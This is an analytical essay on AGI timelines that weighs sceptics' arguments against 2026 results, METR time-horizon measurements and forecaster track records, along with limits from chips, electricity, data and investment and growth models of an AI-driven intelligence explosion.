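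Notes can hold facts, rules and working programs, which cover much of what people learn in a new office job. They are probably worse at holding skills that people acquire by practice and cannot put into words. Nine hours of puzzle games are also weak evidence of how an AI would handle a year of employment. But the freeze can be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and each new model can learn from data that its predecessor never saw. An AI that learns its job in bursts, through notes and frequent replacement by newer models, might still be able to do the work even though it would not meet Bouchard's standard.

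### Video and the physical world

LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text. He argues that most of what the child knows about objects, space and cause comes from this visual data, and that a system trained mainly on text gets this knowledge second-hand. Bouchard claims that AI models cannot learn from video as they learn from text, and that this is an unsolved research problem that more computing power will not fix. Many skills also leave few records of any kind. Hardly anyone films psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations, and a factory worker's unusual tool may not appear in any online video.

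Marcus has named a result that would count against this position. In 2022 he offered to bet that by 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tasks, one of which was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is a good test because it requires vision, touch, planning and adjusting to constant small surprises.

Nobody has met it yet. But Bouchard's flat claim about video was already too strong when it appeared. In June 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, presented V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It let robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories pick up and place new objects in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of attempts. The model did learn from video, but picking up a cup is much easier than cooking dinner, and a cook could not fail that often.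 The results that surprised people in 2026 came from code, proofs and puzzles on a screen. Robotics has had nothing comparable, and the sceptics' predictions have held up best there.

How much this counts against superintelligence depends on the definition. A system could far exceed people in nearly every cognitive domain and still be clumsy. It would then need people or much better robots to carry out physical tasks.

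### Original ideas and judgement

In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical or academic field, despite having been trained on nearly everything written and answering billions of prompts a day. Bouchard doubted that even a millionfold increase in data and computing power would change this.

The question was answered in mathematics a year later. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.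 Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

It is also hard to say who had the idea for the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler setting and then steered the search towards one in which he could perhaps combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Nobody can yet follow the whole proof. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

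In September 2026, Gebru and Bender had argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay against AI companies' hype, that the earlier mathematical breakthroughs AI had made that summer were less novel than they looked. That may be true of some of them, but the argument is hard to extend to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Bouchard's claim that models cannot produce new and correct ideas has failed, at least in mathematics.

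A narrower claim still stands, that today's methods are less suited to work that can't be checked automatically. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search, and the proof-checker could verify every step. Much valuable work has no such checker. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic test. The method is much harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

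METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has begun to test this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, covers abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving here too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the best models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

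Practice inside the companies is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that by September the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure puts tasks of different kinds on one scale. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and then asks how long tasks can get before a model fails too often. If t is the human working time, a model's chance of success roughly follows the curve

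P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here h is the model's *time horizon* at 50% success, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, which may be much shorter.

A model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. An employer who cannot easily check the work cares most about the 99% figure.

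Horizons have grown fast. In January 2026 the leading measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours on software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a professional AI forecaster now at METR, recalls that her median forecast at the time was 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would stay below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Tasks of that length are at the upper edge of what Cotra had expected in January.

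The measurements rest on fewer tasks than the smooth curve suggests. A critic argued in *How to game the METR plot* that one early model's score for tasks of two to four hours depended on six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its models' measured horizons by training them on such contests. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the original trend was not an accident of a few tasks. Long tasks are still scarce, however, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person.

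The more serious criticism concerns how well benchmark tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, his benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's results also varied by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

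Part of that gap may arise because benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can complete, whereas an employee may unknowingly ask for something impossible. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no system could exceed 80% success on them, however short the tasks. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Real work also depends on unwritten context and other people's half-finished code, most of which benchmark tasks leave out. METR's curve has held up well as a record of how fast models improve at self-contained work, but it doesn't show how long a job a company can delegate without supervision.

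### How forecasters did

The best record of what informed people expected is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) made predictions about AI and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to AI results that later occurred. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

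| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. The results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent, since one good method for training language models raises all four scores. The strength of the evidence therefore lies somewhere between about 3 to 1, the ratio for a single result, and 65 to 1.

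Across all 38 questions with known answers, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change hurt them on AI but helped them on green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

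The record therefore gives no general reason to trust one group over the other, but it does give a reason to discount the superforecasters' low expectations for AI. These include the 1% chance they gave that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which experts gave 9%. The record is weaker evidence about the end of the century, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

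People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter span. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the actual result was 82%, and 88% on a test of software repairs, where it was about 81%. Their largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

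Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Someone can predict every benchmark score correctly and still expect AGI to take decades if they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The revenue figure is some evidence against this view, since customers were paying for real use rather than test scores.

### From test scores to general ability

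Benchmarks overstate general ability because they need tasks that somebody can score, and developers can most easily train models on those same tasks. Models therefore improve faster on tests than on work that nobody knows how to grade. Epoch AI makes this point about a benchmark that covers AI research, noting that its problems are clean and give quick feedback, while real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

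But sceptics cannot discount every test after a model passes it. Before the results came in, ARC-AGI-3 was a fair test of whether AI could explore an unknown environment and work out its goals, and frontier models failed it almost completely. If failure in March was evidence for the gap, success in September was evidence against it. Chollet has proposed a criterion that limits how far the goalposts can move, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Models took about five years to reach a high score on his first test and less than six months on the third. ARC Prize is working on a fourth, due in early 2027, meant to measure whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. A high score within months would make the claim of a lasting gap in invention difficult to sustain, while years of failure would give the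 sceptics their best evidence yet.

### Other routes to AGI

Even if language models never close these gaps, another method might reach AGI by 2100. Bouchard's forecast for 2032 does not rule this out. A chance of one in 1,000 over the seven years to 2032 would add up to only about 1% by 2100 if the rate stayed constant, which assumes that researchers in 2090 will be no closer to AGI than those of today. Bouchard does not assume this, and writes that the missing knowledge might come soon or take much longer than 100 years.

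Several of the critics are working on alternatives. LeCun wants to replace text prediction with "world models", which learn from video to predict what will happen next in an abstract form, without predicting every pixel. These models can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. V-JEPA 2 is an early example. Vakde is working with small networks to find methods that need far less data.

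Marcus favours combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried the symbolic half alone. Their program searches for short sets of rules that reproduce each puzzle, and it scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural entry, the score on the competition leaderboard was 31.53%. Frontier systems have since scored far higher, and they too have become partly symbolic. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean, a symbolic checker, and the best ARC-AGI-3 systems write programs and test them. Even if critics are right that a bare language model cannot reach AGI, they may be wrong about the systems that companies build around one.

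The most distant route is brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain, map its connections and simulate them on a computer. This needs no theory of intelligence, and it doesn't require tracking every particle if simulating the brain at the level of nerve cells is good enough. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm, with 302 neurons, in 1986, and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average, and at that pace a map of the human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would be finished around 2107. This projection rests on only two data points, and better microscopes or AI that traces the connections could speed up the work considerably. Researchers would then still have to turn the map into a working simulation. They have had the roundworm's map for forty years and still cannot reproduce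 all of the animal's behaviour from it.

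## Chips, electricity, data and money

Any method of building AGI will require money for chips, electricity and data. AI companies have used more of all three every year, and much of the recent progress has come from that growth. A sceptic can therefore accept that AGI is possible, even with present methods, but doubt that the growth will last long enough to reach it.

### Effective compute

A company can build a more capable model by training it with more computing power, or by finding algorithms and data that get more out of the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in one quantity:

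effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more computing power the old methods would need to reach the same result. If a company uses five times as much computing power as last year, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

The hardware figures in the first column below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The software figure is a best guess from the essay that gives the definition.

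| Growth per year | Epoch AI | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | 5× | 4× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 1.5× |
| Software efficiency | 10× (80% interval: 2× to 50×) | 3×, perhaps 6× |

Using cautious inputs, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective compute of all AI chips combined grows tenfold a year. For the largest training runs, Epoch's central figures multiply to give fiftyfold yearly growth, and even the low end of its range for software gives tenfold.

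Software is the least certain part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the fall at 700-fold over seven years for matching the 2019 model GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's guess is higher partly because it includes gains from the later stages of training, which most studies leave out.

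Some of the measured software gain may itself depend on growing computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of neural network. The transformer was about six times as efficient in tiny training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. That is a very long extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, a company that could not get enough chips to keep adding computing power would also lose much of its yearly software gain. However, Epoch AI points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

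### Chips

Nearly every advanced AI chip comes from one manufacturer, TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print a chip's finest features. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

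Chips are already scarce, and leaders of most major AI companies say they want more than they can buy. The shortage is more severe at some stages of production than at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Packaging capacity grew roughly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the supply of memory and packaging keeps catching up, AI could in theory take about eight times its 2025 share of wafers, leaving fewer for phones and computers, before it needed new leading-edge factories, which take four to five years to build.

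The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute has grown faster than that because companies have also trained for longer and taken a larger share of the world's chips, neither of which can continue for long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which making them longer would not make economic sense. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every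 year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as total chip production.

This makes some simple extrapolations doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that five more years of fivefold annual growth, to 2030, would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. Annual growth of 2.5-fold over the same period would allow runs only about 100 times larger. The remaining factor of 30 would have to come from longer runs and larger shares.

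### Electricity and construction time

An AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and by late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch AI report, concluded that electricity would probably limit scaling first, followed by chip production. It still judged training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030, an increase comparable to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

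*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that American utilities and regulators, used to nearly two decades of flat demand, now struggle to approve and connect new data centers. Some developers can avoid the wait by generating power on site, off the grid. This costs more, but it may be worth it to a company whose expensive chips would otherwise sit idle.

Worldwide, the electricity supply leaves more room for growth for a few years. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres of all kinds will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1.5% in 2024. But the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year while their energy efficiency improves by about 40%, so their power demand rises by roughly 80% a year. If data centres' consumption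 grew at that pace from 2030, it would exceed the world's entire supply in about six years. The present rate of growth therefore has to end in the 2030s unless chip efficiency improves much faster or the world builds power plants far faster than it ever has.

Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a large power plant two to three. These delays accumulate because investors want to see the returns on one step before they pay for the next. On the trend at the time, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but the delays would push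 it to about 2035.

Builders have sometimes beaten such estimates. The company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. In the 2025 analysis, Meta's Hyperion site was due in late 2029 or 2030. But Epoch now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre known today.

### Text and other data

Language models first learn by predicting text, and people write new text much more slowly than companies build data centres. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* (2024) gives an 80% chance that models will use up the stock of suitable human text between 2026 and 2032. If developers balance model size and the amount of text as efficiently as possible, ten times the computing power requires about three times as much text. On that assumption, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations,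 which the paper projects for 2028. After that, there would be too little new text to sustain the current pace of progress. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run, and that would bring the date forward.

So text would run out at about a quarter of the scale that Epoch thought power and chips would allow by 2030. But developers can also train on images, sound and video, on what happens when AI agents act in simulated environments, and on text that models write. Models can get worse if each one learns from the unfiltered output of the last. Genewein and colleagues describe a more promising method, in which a model uses extra computing power on each answer and developers train the next model on the improved answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in a similar way, without training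 on human games.

The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It then needs a supply of problems but no human solutions, so developers can make up for a shortage of text with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often built on such synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the pace of this growth in computing power for no more than a year or two before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

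The shortage of text shows little sign so far of slowing the leading companies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The figures measure how badly each model predicted text it had not seen in training, the ability most exposed to a shortage of text. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. However, the test text was OpenAI's own code, and code is among the easiest kinds of data to generate and check. Progress on subjects where answers can't be checked automatically could still slow when human text runs out, which would leave AI with the uneven abilities that sceptics already point to.

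### Money

Investment may well be the first limit to slow everything else. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Such spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. If it kept growing at the recent rate of these companies' investment, about 70% a year, it would rise from 1% to 10% of the world's present output in a little over four years. Once the leading developers have taken up the spare chips, total spending would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling their computing power annually. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

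Revenue has so far given investors some reason to continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing about fourfold a year. If AI raises output across the economy, it can also help pay for its own expansion, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model.

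Shares in AI companies fell between October and December 2026. This is modest evidence of a slowdown in the next few years and almost no evidence of one later in the century. Share prices reflect expected earnings rather than planned chip purchases, and lower prices mainly make it harder to raise new money. Since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, a spending cut decided this winter would mostly affect the computing power available from 2028 onwards. Cancelled orders or failed loans would be much stronger evidence. What companies have already built could remain useful even after a crash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) compares data centres with the fibre-optic cables that telecom companies laid around 2000, which eventually proved useful even though many investors had the timing and financing wrong. Chips age faster than cables, so the comparison fits the buildings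 and power lines better than the hardware inside them.

### What slower growth does to the odds

If spending on new chips stopped growing, the world's stock of computing power would still rise quickly for a few years, because each year's purchases would add to a stock that is still small. Eventually its growth would settle near the rate at which chips get cheaper, historically about 30% a year. To see how such a slowdown affects forecasts, suppose that every tenfold rise in training compute has the same chance p of producing AGI, provided that the earlier rises have not. A year in which compute grows by a factor g covers log₁₀ g of a tenfold rise, so

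chance of AGI that year = 1 − (1 − p)^(log₁₀ g).

With p at 20%, purely for illustration, the results are:

| Growth in compute over the year | Share of a tenfold rise | Chance of AGI that year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.60 | 12.6% |
| 1.3× | 0.11 | 2.5% |

A slow year carries about a fifth as much chance as a fast one. The slowdown matters less if better software also counts. With threefold software gains in both cases, effective compute grows 12-fold in the fast year and 3.9-fold in the slow one, which is a little over half as much growth on a logarithmic scale. If software gains shrink when computing power stops growing, the slow year's chance is somewhere between a fifth and a half of the fast year's.

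The equal-chance assumption is disputable. If current methods lack something essential, as LeCun and Bouchard believe, more computing power may add almost nothing to the chance of AGI until somebody finds what is missing. In that case, the chance depends more on years of research than on chips. Someone who thinks AGI needs roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime would concentrate the probability around that amount. Each tenfold increase in computing power that fails to produce AGI is also some evidence that scaling will not lead to it, which should lower p for the next increase.

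Under this assumption, a slowdown in the growth of computing power lowers short forecasts much more than long ones. The chance of AGI in the four years to the end of 2030 is 42% if computing power grows fourfold a year, and 10% if it grows 1.3-fold. By 2100, 1.3-fold growth would multiply computing power about 270 million times, as much as fourfold growth does in 14 years, and the chance of AGI would be 85%. Chips may not keep improving for that long. If they stopped improving in 2050 and spending stayed flat, the chance would level off at about 46%, not counting any gains from software.

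Limits on chips, power, data and money therefore give real support to the view that AGI will not arrive this decade, but much less to the view that it will not arrive this century. The trends can probably continue until about 2030, as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues, but several of the sources of growth run out around then, and anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s because of the recent pace should allow for a slower one. Even if computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year, a person would need to put p at about 0.1% to get a 1% chance of AGI by 2100, or at about 0.4% if chips stopped improving in 2050. To choose a figure that low, they would have to be convinced that today's methods cannot work at any scale and that researchers will not find better ones, because a shortage of chips or electricity could not justify it.

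## How AI that improves AI could speed up or fade out

Shortages of chips, power and money would matter less if AI systems took over the research that makes AI more efficient. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

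That conclusion needs a further premise, because there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever 22% better than the first.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10% gain then leads to another 10% gain, and the gains compound. As evidence, Chalmers noted that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly more intelligent than an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies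 that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

In Bostrom's 2014 version, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to it (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how much effort each further gain takes). If effort rises while recalcitrance stays low, growth explodes. In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He gives plausible examples of easy gains, such as simplifying the first brain emulation so that it runs faster. Thorstad accepts several of them but objects that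 they support a quick burst of progress, not sustained progress.

### The growth model

Both arguments depend on whether research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Economists already had a model of this contest, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be software efficiency, so that a doubling of A halves the computing power a given task needs, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

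dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ.

The exponent λ describes the benefit of having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 41% more, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, R grows in step with A even on a fixed stock of chips, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing R with A gives

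growth rate of A = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, a doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency, and with it the automated workforce, by 2.8. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so the larger workforce completes it in less time. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.6, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows.

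With λ at 0.5, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) each time A doubles:

| r | β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 11% less | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | the same | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 16% more | 21.3 |

At r = 1.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 9.2 units of time. No physical process can double infinitely many times, so r must fall below 1 at some point. The model can therefore describe only how an explosion begins.

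### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. When A and R both grow at steady rates, the model implies that r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. For instance, if efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the model to three subfields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, and output by earlier estimates of average efficiency growth.

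| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates point to acceleration, but two of the intervals extend well below 1. The data are also weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" that language models adopted from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that each subfield progressed at a constant rate, because they had only an average growth rate for each one and no year-by-year record of efficiency.

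They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r comes to about 0.96. Changing what counts as research can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

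In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast AI would progress if the central estimates held. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the estimates for the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

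This result depends heavily on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months. Efficiency would also have to rise about 15-million-fold, compared with 360-fold in the original calculation, which makes r much more likely to fall below 1 before then.

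Another simplification makes the estimate too cautious. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress, but full automation could suddenly and greatly enlarge the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a researcher a day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

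The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that they would be too high if part of the measured software gain came from growing computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. It is also hard to say how many additional researchers a smarter system is worth. The model treats a more capable AI as more copies of the old one, but even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 could probably do very little AI research.

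### Experiments on a fixed stock of compute

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips, they may have to wait to run experiments. How much this slows them depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a large team might make up for a shortage of chips by designing its experiments more carefully and running fewer. If they are complements, extra researchers cannot make up for the shortage.

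Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, companies use 2% more computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used above, with γ as the weight of computing power in research, they are:

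| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. An explosion driven by software alone is therefore very unlikely if σ is below 1.

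The case where σ equals 1 also supports the sceptics. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, so computing was 59% of the total. A fuller accounting by Ho and Whitfill gives about 75%, and they settle on two-thirds. Only a third of r then counts towards the loop, which reduces even their highest estimate of r from 1.89 to 0.63.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more computing power per employee. In the simplest version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, so computing power and labor are strong substitutes.

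Their alternative version uses the same companies and years but measures computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements, the opposite of the first version's conclusion.

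The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which especially undermines the second version. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

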